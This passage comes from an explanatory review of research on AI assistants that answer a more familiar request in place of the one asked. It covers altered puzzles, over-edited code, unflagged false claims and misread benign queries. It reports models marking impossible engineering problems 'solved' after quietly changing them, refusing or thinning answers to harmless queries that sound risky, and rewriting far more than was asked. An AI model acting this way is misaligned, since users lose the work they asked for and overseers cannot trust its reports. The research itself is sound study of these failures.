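Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode passed the check on nearly every puzzle but then got most of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with and without reasoning, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model more rigid. Jang and colleagues suspect that the rigidity comes from reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces most reasoning models. Their comparisons can't isolate its effect, because a reasoning model differs from its non-reasoning counterpart both in what training rewarded and in how much it writes before answering.

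They also devised a measure of how far a model's working drifts towards the famous solution, which they call the contamination ratio. They split the working into p paragraphs and convert each paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same for the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. Then they count the paragraphs that lie closer to the original:

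contamination ratio = (1/p) × Σ 1[ cos(rᵢ, original) > cos(rᵢ, altered) ]

Here rᵢ is the i-th paragraph, cos is cosine similarity (higher when two texts are closer in meaning), and 1[…] is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 0.6.

Accuracy hardly changed while the ratio stayed below about 0.4, but fell steeply above that. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the drift tended to grow as their reasoning went on. The measure is crude because a paragraph that considers the famous solution only to reject it will probably count as contaminated. That could be one reason low ratios hardly affected accuracy.

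Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which the models overrode a condition. In "interpretation overload", a model tries one reading after another and abandons the straightforward one. In one puzzle about breeding rabbits, the first pair was permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, reinterpreted the infertility as temporary, and produced the Fibonacci sequence. In "input distrust", a model treats part of the prompt as the user's mistake. One prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but a model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", a model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more conspicuous ones.

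The puzzles are better evidence than the mathematics, because three of the six mathematical examples in the paper have faulty answer keys. One is to find every x that makes (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equal 2, and its key includes −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another is to find the least possible value of a + b when b can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value. A third is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/ghi, where the letters stand for the digits 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive numbers. The key gives 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84. A model that solved these problems correctly would have been marked wrong, so if faults are as common in the other 78 mathematical items, a low score there could partly reflect correct answers.

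*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to reasoning. It tested models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a changed answer. Models that were almost perfect on the originals did much worse on the variants. By human grading, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and the more direct GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Reasoning models from Google and Anthropic also beat more direct models from the same companies, by 10 and 8 points. The paired models differ in more than reasoning, so these gaps don't measure its effect alone, but they make it hard to argue that reasoning models are generally worse at this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which this paper counts as a reasoning model, also did badly on the altered riddles, which weakens the case that reasoning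 explains Gemini 3.1 Pro's success there.

The title refers to models that confidently repeat a memorised solution, or its justification, when it no longer fits. In one classic puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a fire, armed killers and lions that haven't eaten for three years, and he picks the lions because they must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days. One model still chose the lions, wrongly explaining that they would be dead or extremely weak.

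Prompting helped a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, to avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions, and to check the answer against the question. Five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 percentage points. Qwen, the best of the five, solved 56.4% of the variants, up from 49.7%.

No single amount of reasoning suited every model and problem. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its score on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 33% to 54%, but its score on the original problems fell from 75% to 31%. By contrast, o4-mini scored higher on altered problems when allowed more reasoning effort.

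### Tests on newer models

Much of this evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced. The best recent evidence about simple questions comes from Google DeepMind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel of older systems had failed it. They tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they finished collecting prompts. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

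If the errors were independent, the figure would be lower, because a model that is right 98% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 72% of the time. The remaining failures therefore seem to cluster on particular prompts, and 73% of the wrong answers across the test involved visual perception. The prompts aren't altered versions of famous problems, so a high score doesn't prove that models have stopped defaulting to stock answers. But it does suggest that the best current models seldom get simple plain-text questions wrong.

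Yang and Wang (2026) used a test closer to the riddle design in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them about flaws. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30 impossible problems. The older Opus 4.8 rejected 7, and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2.

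Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In all 12, the model pointed out the flaw, but in 11 it then solved a corrected problem and reported the original as solved. One problem described a beam whose left end must lift off its support, but gave a gauge reading that showed the end moving down. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, discarded the reading, calculated the lift and marked the problem solved.

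In these cases, the model replaced the problem in the prompt with a solvable one. An engineer who reads the whole reply learns about the correction, but software that checks only the status does not detect it. Yang and Wang retested four models with the status "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones. The reporting options therefore caused some of the apparent failures to reject bad problems.

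Some recent evidence goes against the idea that models favour a puzzle's original solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from public logic puzzles so that each had several valid solutions, including the original. When two models agreed on a solution, it was the original in 32% to 37% of cases, compared with the 42% expected from random choice. However, the puzzles weren't famous, and nobody knows whether the models had encountered them in training. If the models hadn't memorised the original solutions, a tendency to repeat memorised answers would be hard to detect.

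None of these newer tests uses altered versions of riddles or classic puzzles on the models released since mid-2026. The effect has probably shrunk a great deal in the best models, as the gap between common and rare tasks did with o1, and would probably be easier to find on harder items. Rerunning the 30 riddle pairs, with reasoning on and off, would take few resources and would settle part of the question.

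### Typing errors and trick questions

Altered puzzles are designed to mislead, so a 49% failure rate on riddles rewritten to look like other riddles is very weak evidence of how often an assistant mishandles ordinary requests, which rarely resemble a famous text with one word changed.

Real users also make mistakes, and a helpful assistant should allow for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 of every 100 people who type in the cowboy riddle want the famous version, and that 2% of those misremember the last day as Monday. About two people would then type the altered riddle by accident for every one who meant it. The famous answer about the horse would be the better guess, for the same reason that a rewrite can be the better guess when a user's request is vague. Ideally, the assistant would give that answer and mention that the usual riddle ends on a Friday.

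A model could reasonably take a changed day of the week for a typing error, but not "permanently infertile" or a statement that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, since nobody types those by accident. Jang and colleagues tested this defence by adding a note that the problem had no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as written. Across three wordings of the note, Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, with margins of error of about seven points. On the original problems, it scored 75% without the note and between 74% and 81% with it. Suspicion of typing errors might therefore explain some of the failures, but the model still got most of the altered problems wrong even with the note. The faulty answer keys affect these figures too.

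The strongest reply to the charge that these tests trick models is that some models understood the altered condition before overriding it. The rabbit and Tower of Hanoi cases are examples, and the high pass rates on the check suggest there were many more. But the check is lenient, because a model can pass if its early working resembles any step of the correct solution, even if it never states or accepts the altered condition.

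Some altered conditions also look like mistakes, and a model may correct them. In a puzzle from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The expected answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and gave the answer to the standard puzzle, three in four. The phrase does look like a slip, and the user could have objected because the model stated its correction.

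Even a clear override differs somewhat from a recast request. The user with the bus draft asked for one type of task and received another, while someone who asks the altered Monty Hall question does get a solution to a probability problem, but to the wrong one. The altered riddles are a closer match, because the assistant treats a plain question about days of the week as a riddle. In both cases, resemblance to something familiar outweighed the words in the prompt. Possible causes include reward for familiar readings and simple memorisation.

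The puzzle studies also provide little evidence about whether models tell users when they answer a familiar problem instead of the one asked. Fascendini and colleagues required a one-sentence explanation, so a model whose answer relied on a horse had to mention it. Their scoring didn't record whether any model added that the famous riddle has a different ending, which a user would need to know to notice the switch.

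## Tests with everyday requests

Most people ask assistants for practical help, such as fixing a bug, writing a paragraph of a thesis or choosing a present. Unlike riddles, these requests rarely have a single right answer, so it is hard to prove that an assistant did something other than what was asked. One solution is to break something that worked and ask the assistant to fix it.

### Small repairs returned as rewrites

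In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, checked that each function then failed its tests, and asked models to fix it. No fix required changing more than two lines. In one function, only one line was wrong, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that checked the input, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix and the 60-line version pass the same five tests. A developer who needed only the repair would have to review the extra code that made the function more robust.

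To measure this, the researchers compared each working repair with the smallest possible one:

excess = d(model's repair, broken code) − d(smallest repair, broken code)

Here d is the number of names, symbols and keywords that must change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of 0 means the model changed no more than it needed to. The excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings, or roughly an extra fifth of the function. GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort averaged 0.299, more than four times the figure for Claude Opus 4.7, which also fixed most of the bugs.

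Among 530 especially large rewrites from five models, 63.2% solved the programming task from scratch instead of patching the existing code, and 34.7% changed what the function returned or did to other data. A language model assigned these labels, and a rewrite could have more than one. In a human check of 100 large rewrites, 82.3% of those that could be classified contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. Zhu and colleagues call the problem a "task-framing mismatch" because the models behave as if the user had asked for robust code. This is very close to recasting, and writing a robust function is a plausible familiar category, though the experiment did not measure familiarity separately.

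The wording of the request may explain some of this. It ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as permission to add things. A second version, which added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, is a better test of recasting. With that instruction, excess fell in all 50 settings, and the average dropped by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. Slightly more of the repairs also worked. The other two-thirds of the excess remained despite the instruction, although "as much as possible" leaves some room for judgement.

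Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with different rewards. Rewarding it only for passing the tests left an excess of 0.189 on types of bug it hadn't trained on. When the reward also penalised unnecessary edits, the excess was 0.050 and slightly more repairs passed. This fits the theory that a difference in reward between two readings of a request shapes what a model does by default. But it doesn't show that reward training created the habit in commercial models, whose rewards are unknown.

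Evidence about prose is weaker. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own second draft. The models worked under several instructions, including to make minimal edits and to correct only the grammar. Their versions moved further in meaning than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. One student wrote that America wasn't ready because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason but leaves the conclusion unchanged.

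However, the models also received the expert's comments, many of which concerned claims and evidence. A model told to fix only the grammar but also given a list of weaknesses in the argument has conflicting instructions. The comments can't be the only cause of the changes, because Abdulhai and colleagues found even larger shifts in emotional language when the models edited without them. Still, results obtained with the comments are a poor guide to how often a plain request for light editing produces a rewrite.

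A broad rewrite can also make a change of meaning harder to catch. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a DeepSeek model acting as judge rejected an edit that only turned "often" into "always", then approved a fuller rewrite containing the same change, which it called minor. Human readers may do better or worse.

### Writing tasks built on a false claim

An assistant can also do the requested task but leave out something the user needed to know. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 short requests, each containing a false claim. A language model drafted the requests, and the researchers checked them by hand. One asks for the key features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, though the car reached customers in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when given this request alone. The researchers then put the same sentence inside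 a routine writing task, where the user was preparing a literature review, wanted formal academic prose in LaTeX (a format for scientific documents), and told the model to stick to exactly what the prompt outlined. This time the model described the features of a 2008 debut without correcting the date.

Chen and colleagues call this correction suppression. They gave each of eight models up to ten differently worded writing tasks per claim, and counted a claim as suppressed if the model corrected it alone but accepted it without hedging in any of the ten. The rates ran from 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 89.6% for GPT-5.1. Since a user normally sends one prompt, these figures overstate what a user would typically meet. The researchers also ran a test with a single complete writing task per claim, and its rates were much lower:

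| Model | Corrected the claim when it stood alone | Accepted it in at least one of up to ten writing tasks, after correcting it alone | Accepted it in a single writing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

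Even the last column needs care, because the writing tasks discouraged commentary. Chen and colleagues measured this effect in the first four models in the table. With a 50-word limit and no instruction about commentary, the models accepted between 10% and 26% of the claims. Implicit discouragement, such as "without any extra explanations", raised this to between 18% and 34%. When told to state everything as fact and add no caveats, the models accepted between 55% and 97%. A user who gives that instruction has more or less asked the model not to correct the claim, though presumably without knowing that it was false.

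Lack of space is a poor explanation for the rest. In a test that included the mild discouragement, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 14.7% of claims with no length limit and 39.5% with a limit of 3,000 words, which leaves ample room for a correction. GPT-5.1's acceptance rate barely changed between the two conditions. Perhaps a word limit makes some models more likely to treat a request as an order for finished copy.

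The models readily pointed out a problem when answering a question, but often didn't when writing text for a document. It would be a stretch to call this recasting, since the user asked for a paragraph and got one, but it may help explain why assistants recast requests without saying so. An assistant that returns a rewritten opinion piece is also writing text for a document, and may be less inclined to add that the user had asked for something else.

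The researchers also examined how Qwen3.5-9B internally processed 134 claims that it had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted in a writing task. Its internal representations of the claims' words were almost identical in the two conditions. Its surprisal, a measure of how low a probability it gave those words, was also nearly the same (the correlation was 0.96). They conclude that the model detects the error in both cases and that the writing task affects only how it responds.

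The measurements count against the idea that a writing task makes the model process the claim differently. They are weaker evidence that the model detects falsehoods, because an unusual but true sentence would also register as surprising, and the 134 pairs include no true claims for comparison. The better evidence that the model had the facts is that it had corrected the same claims when they stood alone.

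Chen and colleagues used the internal differences to build two interventions. The first, correction direction steering, takes the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, h, and averages the difference between the two conditions:

direction = average of [ h(claim alone) − h(claim in a writing task) ]

new state = old state + α × direction

They scaled the direction to length 1, set α to 10, and added it at a middle layer each time Qwen produced a word or word fragment. Qwen then corrected 58.2% of the 134 claims in their writing tasks, up from 0%. But its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.6% to 61.0%.

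The second method, dynamic payload amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the part of the prompt that receives much more attention in the model's late layers than in its early ones, usually the false claim, and strengthens that part's influence on the reply. It restored 32.8% of the corrections without lowering the test score, while telling the model to check facts restored 20.5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, which already corrected 39.6% of these claims, the two methods reached 53.7% and 50.0%, and the instruction didn't help.

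The correction scores cover only false claims, so they don't measure whether a steered model would also start objecting to true ones. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

### Answering the part that works

A request can contain both a sound question and a false statement. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from students. One states that quenching is the same as tempering (they are different treatments for metal), then asks how enthalpy, a measure of energy, applies to metalworking. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and didn't mention the false statement. When the researchers asked it whether the question had a problem, it identified the error at once.

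They call this pattern partial-task satisfaction, in which the model answers the part it can and treats that as the whole task. It appeared in about 25% of the 646 cases they reviewed, all of which involved a fault that GPT-4 had spotted when asked to look for one but had missed when simply answering. The student did ask about enthalpy, so the reply is more an incomplete answer than an answer to a different question, but it could leave the student believing that quenching and tempering are the same.

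A larger group, about 35%, looks more like recasting, because GPT-4 did arithmetic on a situation that made no sense. In one question, Jake holds 561 clubs from a collection of card decks that contains only 543, and GPT-4 was asked how many are left in the deck after he returns 111. It answered 93, which is 543 − 561 + 111. It had treated an impossible story as a routine word problem, and math is a common kind of training task, as the data for Olmo 3 illustrates. In about another 12% of cases, GPT-4 gave a useful-sounding response when it should have said that the question was unanswerable.

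The main results may exaggerate the gap between spotting faults and acting on them. Four older models recognised the fault in 10% to 35% of cases when they simply answered, and in 75% to 95% when asked whether the question had an issue. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that always replied "yes" would have scored 100% on the second measure. The first measure was strict, because a reply succeeded only if it identified the fault and did not also give a substantive answer that assumed corrected premises. A reply that corrected the statement about quenching and then explained enthalpy, which is probably what the student would want, might have counted as a failure.

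The gap has almost certainly narrowed since, given how well the best current models did on Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems.

Ahn and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-72B to decide, before writing anything else, whether to diagnose a question or answer it, which raised its success rate from 10.8% to 67.8%. Some errors remained after this kind of training, including one they call silent typo-repair. A question about a robot arm gave the gears negative weights, and the model solved it as though the weights were positive. It was sensible to assume a typing error, but the model didn't mention the assumption, so the user had no chance to say that the minus sign came from a mistake in a formula elsewhere.

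### Requests that change midway

People also change their minds, or think aloud about changing them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), introduces Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool use. In one task, a user asks for the cost of a purchase that includes four bags, then wonders about buying two instead. The answer is $150 if the user settles on two, but remains $300 if the user rejects the idea.

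The researchers ran several versions of every task on eight models. The average share of correct final answers was:

| What happens to the request | Everything in one message | Information spread over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stays as it was | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| User asks clarifying questions that change nothing | Not tested | 51.0% |
| User proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
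| User proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Spreading the same information over several messages causes by far the largest loss, 36 points. The assistant fails to put the request together from its parts, and software that restates the whole conversation as one prompt might recover some of the loss. A rejected proposal takes off another 8 points, but harmless clarifying questions already take off more than 4, so the rejected idea itself accounts for less than 4.

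Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model had solved without interruption but failed after the user proposed and then rejected a change. In 59.6% of these failures, the final response contained the rejected idea. When the user accepted the change instead, 31.0% of such failures contained the old requirement. In the shopping example, a model making the first kind of error would give the price of two bags to someone who had just decided to keep four.

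This is a substituted request, but familiarity can't be the reason, since two bags are no more familiar than four. The substitute came from earlier in the conversation. An assistant may therefore answer a question the user didn't ask because training made that question attractive, or simply because the user mentioned it. To separate these explanations, a test would need to vary how common the rejected option is. For example, a user could consider and reject a full rewrite of the draft in one conversation, and some rarer treatment of it in another.

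Susceptibility varies widely between models. Across all four types of task, Qwen3-8B scored about 19 points lower when the user rejected a change than in the uninterrupted conversation, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 3 points lower. The losses grow with repetition. Across four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, and four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8.1.

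### Harmless needs read as harmful

Sometimes a request's wording fits two purposes, and the assistant has to guess which one the user has in mind. Someone who asks how to run an Instagram page that imitates a celebrity might be planning a scam or studying marketing. For *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CarryOnBench, from 398 such queries. Each query sounds harmful but has a harmless purpose. It comes with a checklist of the information that would serve that purpose, with about 18 items on average.

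Given only the query, 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the items. When the prompt also stated the harmless purpose, the range rose to about 25% to 72%. Users who needed material for a marketing class got a refusal or a thin answer. Unlike a plain refusal, a thin answer can come close to a recast, especially if it replaces the requested information with general safety advice.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to misread intent, since the models evidently had the knowledge. That is probably part of the reason, but users who state their purpose also tell the model which topics to cover. Even an assistant with no suspicions would struggle to guess from a question about imitating a celebrity that the user wanted to know how brands develop a tone of voice. The first-turn scores were therefore low partly because the user hadn't yet given that information.

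Most models can correct a misreading once the user clarifies the request. When simulated users followed up by explaining their harmless purpose, the share of items in the next reply rose 16.4 points above a model's average, whereas protesting without adding information lowered it by 7.1 points. Over a whole conversation, models supplied 37.0% to 75.2% of the items when the user clarified, and 15.3% to 49.6% when the user only protested, rephrased or made small talk.

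Models may also abandon a suspicious reading too easily. For every model, an AI judge rated a reply harmful in a larger share of conversations after clarification than on the first turn. The increase was 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. The simulated users were all honest, but a scammer could also claim to be taking a marketing class. That possibility is a reason to read these requests more suspiciously, but not a reason to rewrite the bus draft.

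### Vague requests and missing information

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that are vague from the start. They use "task alignment" to mean working out which task the user intends before doing it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the user's goal is hidden, and the assistant sees only the conversation.

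In one case the simulated user wants a particular toy excavator but opens with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns and decides when to go ahead. After each turn, in a separate conversation, the researchers have it rank 15 candidate tasks, including the intended one. When they went ahead, the 14 models usually ranked a different task first. They ranked the intended task first in 22.0% of shopping conversations, 27.6% of those about professional work and 32.2% of those about coding, compared with 6.7% for random guessing.

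GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions hardly asked anything and typically went ahead after one or two turns. Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns but still ranked the right product first in only 15.8% of shopping conversations, against 12.9% for GPT-5.4. All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so assistants that reason by default may do better.

To see whether the task was feasible, Dai and colleagues had 50 people play the assistant, using five products and clearer opening requests. The people ranked the right product first 48.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the best model and about 25% for the typical model. With so few products, the gap between the people and the best model could be due to chance. When the researchers gave the models the people's conversations, the typical score rose to 49.5%, about level with the people. So the models could identify the right product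 from good answers, but their own questions hadn't drawn out those answers.

Reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3.5-9B's overconfidence more than it improved its accuracy. After training, the model ranked the right product first in 23.6% of a set of shopping conversations, up from 15.2%. The share in which it was wrong and relatively confident fell from 53.0% to 18.8%.

None of these rates measures recasting, because nobody could identify one particular toy excavator from "something to keep him busy". An assistant that chooses the wrong item has guessed badly, and its mistake is acting on the guess without asking enough questions. A request counts as recast only if its wording settles what the user wants, or at least rules out what the assistant did.

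In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) offer a practical way to tell these situations apart. They start with a complete task and alter the user's request in a known way, introducing a fault in the user's intention, a premise, a parameter (such as a price limit) or the expression. They then work out what the altered request literally asks for, and run both it and the original task through the same automatic checker. Leaving out a price limit should let more products qualify. Replacing a true fact with a false one should change the correct result, but roundabout phrasing should leave it the same.

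If a request is worded in a roundabout way but asks for the same result as a plain one, it still gives the reader everything necessary. An assistant that does a different task has misread the request, and if that task is also a more familiar one, the assistant has recast the request. If the price limit is missing, several products fit, and no reader could tell which one the user would accept. If the request contains a false fact, an assistant can follow the words exactly and still produce something the user can't use, as happened with the Tesla paragraph.

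The user with the bus draft made her request clear. If she had pasted in the draft and typed only "thoughts?", she could have wanted a rewrite, a list of objections or a few words of encouragement. The assistant could then have asked which she wanted, or picked one and told her so. If a study counted every wrong guess about "thoughts?" as a recast, its recast rate would depend mainly on how vague the researchers had made the prompts.

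## What conversation logs show

In most of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what a good reply had to contain. Conversation logs contain requests from people who really wanted something, but usually the only record of what they wanted is what they typed.

AI companies have the largest logs but usually can't share them because the conversations are private, as OpenAI explains on its alignment blog. The main public substitute is WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish what they typed. They used a chatbot hosted on Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, so they probably knew more about software than most people.

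### Failures that nobody mentioned

Potts and Sudhof sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals, explicit material and attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. AI models labelled 62,557 of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted to the failure, and in 9% the user reacted to one problem but missed another.

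In one conversation, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019. The chatbot named Baltimore and gave a figure of 348 homicides. When the user asked about Chicago, it gave 492. When the user asked again which city had the most homicides, it named Chicago and didn't mention its earlier answer. The user never complained, which makes this an invisible failure, but it isn't a recast because the chatbot was trying to answer the right question.

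The closest category to recasting is the silent mismatch, where the assistant pursues the wrong goal and neither the user nor the assistant mentions it. It was one of the three most common types of invisible failure, each of which outnumbered the 7,632 visible failures. If the labels are right, silent mismatches occurred in at least 12% of the failed conversations and more than 7% of all conversations.

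This figure could overstate or understate the rate of silent recasting, because it includes mismatches where the substitute was no more familiar than the request and leaves out undisclosed recasts that the user noticed. If the user with the bus draft had written back "I said not to rewrite it", her conversation would have counted as a visible failure.

The 79% figure needs a correction too. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the log has no record of how they reacted to the reply. In longer conversations, only half of the failures were invisible. The other half must account for nearly all of the 13,189 failures that users reacted to, so the longer conversations contained roughly 26,000 failures and the single-message ones about 36,000. Nearly three-quarters of the invisible failures therefore come from conversations that ended with the chatbot's first reply. Some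 of those users were presumably misled, but others may have seen the problem and closed the window.

### How AI models labelled the conversations

Potts and Sudhof each read a sample of 100 conversations to work out the failure types. They then supervised two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as they labelled 1,000 conversations, compared their answers and refined the instructions. The final procedure has two stages. In the first, those two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately check a conversation for 63 signals, such as the user correcting the assistant or the assistant missing the user's intent. In the second, Opus 4.6 reads a short report of those signals, including where the three models disagreed, but not the conversation itself. It then decides whether there was a failure, whether the user reacted, and which types of failure apply.

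To check the second stage, Potts and Sudhof compared Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. They report plain agreement and Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that two labellers agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

| What the two models labelled | Agreement when reading only the signals | Agreement when reading only the conversation |
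|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a failure, and whether it was visible | 94% (κ 0.84) | 86% (κ 0.62) |
| All types of invisible failure | 94% (κ 0.81) | 84% (κ 0.52) |
| Silent mismatch | 89% (κ 0.73) | 75% (κ 0.50) |
| Walkaway (the user stops without getting what they needed) | 91% (κ 0.81) | 49% (κ 0.16) |

Potts and Sudhof chose the signals-only method because it produced the most agreement. But two models given the same summary are likely to agree even when the summary is wrong. The right-hand column shows a harder test, in which the models disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether a conversation contained a silent mismatch. Nobody could compare the labels with what the users thought, so even models that agreed perfectly could share an error. How much that error would affect the estimated rate depends on how common real failures are.

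An earlier version of the study used a simpler labelling method on WildChat, which provides a rough check on the results. The share of failures that were invisible was almost the same, at 78%, but the ranking of failure types differed. Drift, in which the conversation moves away from the user's original goal, was the most common type in the earlier version, whereas walkaway was the most common in the later one. Drift includes cases where the assistant responds to its own interpretation instead of the user's intent, which is very close to a silent mismatch. The finding that many failures pass without comment therefore seems fairly secure, but the number in any one category depends a good deal on how the models apply the labels.

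The standards applied by the labelling models could also be strict. In one of Potts and Sudhof's examples, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for the first meeting of a group of teachers at a school. The chatbot wrote generic directions and ran over the limit. Exceeding the limit was a clear mistake, but the labelling model mainly cited the chatbot's failure to ask which grade or subject the group taught. Someone who wants 75 words might well prefer a generic draft to answering questions first. The 63% rate partly reflects this strict standard.

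Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing. The measure of association divides how often a failure type and a subject occur together by how often they would by chance. It can be misleading because it covers only failed conversations. A chatbot writing a story has few opportunities to get facts wrong, so mismatches could make up a larger share of its failures even if it misread story requests no more often than other requests. Story requests also leave a lot unsaid, so the labelling model has to guess what the user had in mind.

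If mismatches came mainly from unfamiliar requests, they should cluster in rare kinds of task. Writing is the most common use of WildChat, accounting for 61.9% of a sample of 1,000 prompts that its creators classified as creative writing, help with writing, or other tasks. This counts slightly against unfamiliarity as the explanation, although "creative writing" can include many unusual requests.

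### The same prompts on newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so Potts and Sudhof had newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the new ones.

In the earlier version of the study, an AI judge, Opus 4.6, examined 1,038 failures and predicted that the underlying problem would probably persist in 94% of them, and in 97% of the 124 silent mismatches, if a much more capable model had replied. It attributed most failures to the chatbot's behavior, such as guessing when it could have asked, and not to missing knowledge. That may be true of the old failures, but newer models evidently behave better as well as knowing more. The two samples differ, since the judge also saw longer conversations, but a drop of more than three-quarters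 is hard to reconcile with its prediction.

The true drop may be smaller. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 helped to label the new replies and also wrote some of them. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labels for the original conversations are reliable because the labelling models were far more capable than the models they were judging. That advantage disappears when a model judges its own replies or those of its peers, and any mistake that all three would make could be labelled a success. WildChat is also public, and developers train on it (the Olmo 3 data includes some of its prompts), so the newer models may have been trained on these requests.

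Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because every conversation in the rerun ended with the new reply, so no user could react to it. The mix of failure types is more informative, and it looked similar for old and new models. If that holds, silent mismatches became much rarer, as did other failures, but did not disappear.

The signals show what changed in the replies. The next table compares the original replies with those of Sonnet 4.6, and its last column gives the κ between labelling models for each signal in the main study:

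| Signal | Original replies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without clarifying the request | 39.5% | 21.7% | 0.21 |
| Makes an assumption without saying so | 15.8% | 10.0% | 0.20 |
| Gives more than the user asked for | 17.2% | 27.9% | 0.10 |

The second row is most relevant to silent recasting, since an assistant that answers a different request without comment is assuming what the user wants. The rise in the third row suggests a different way of handling uncertainty. An assistant that can't tell whether the owner of the bus draft wants objections or better prose might now supply both. She would get her list of objections, but would have to find it next to a rewrite she had ruled out.

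The labelling models agreed poorly on these signals. They gave the same label for over-delivery in 80% of cases, but this was barely better than chance (κ = 0.10). Random disagreement alone wouldn't produce an increase of almost 11 points, because it affects old and new replies alike. A shared bias could, for instance if the models label any long reply as over-delivery. The direction of each change is plausible, but the sizes could be quite inaccurate.

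### Calculations that came back as code

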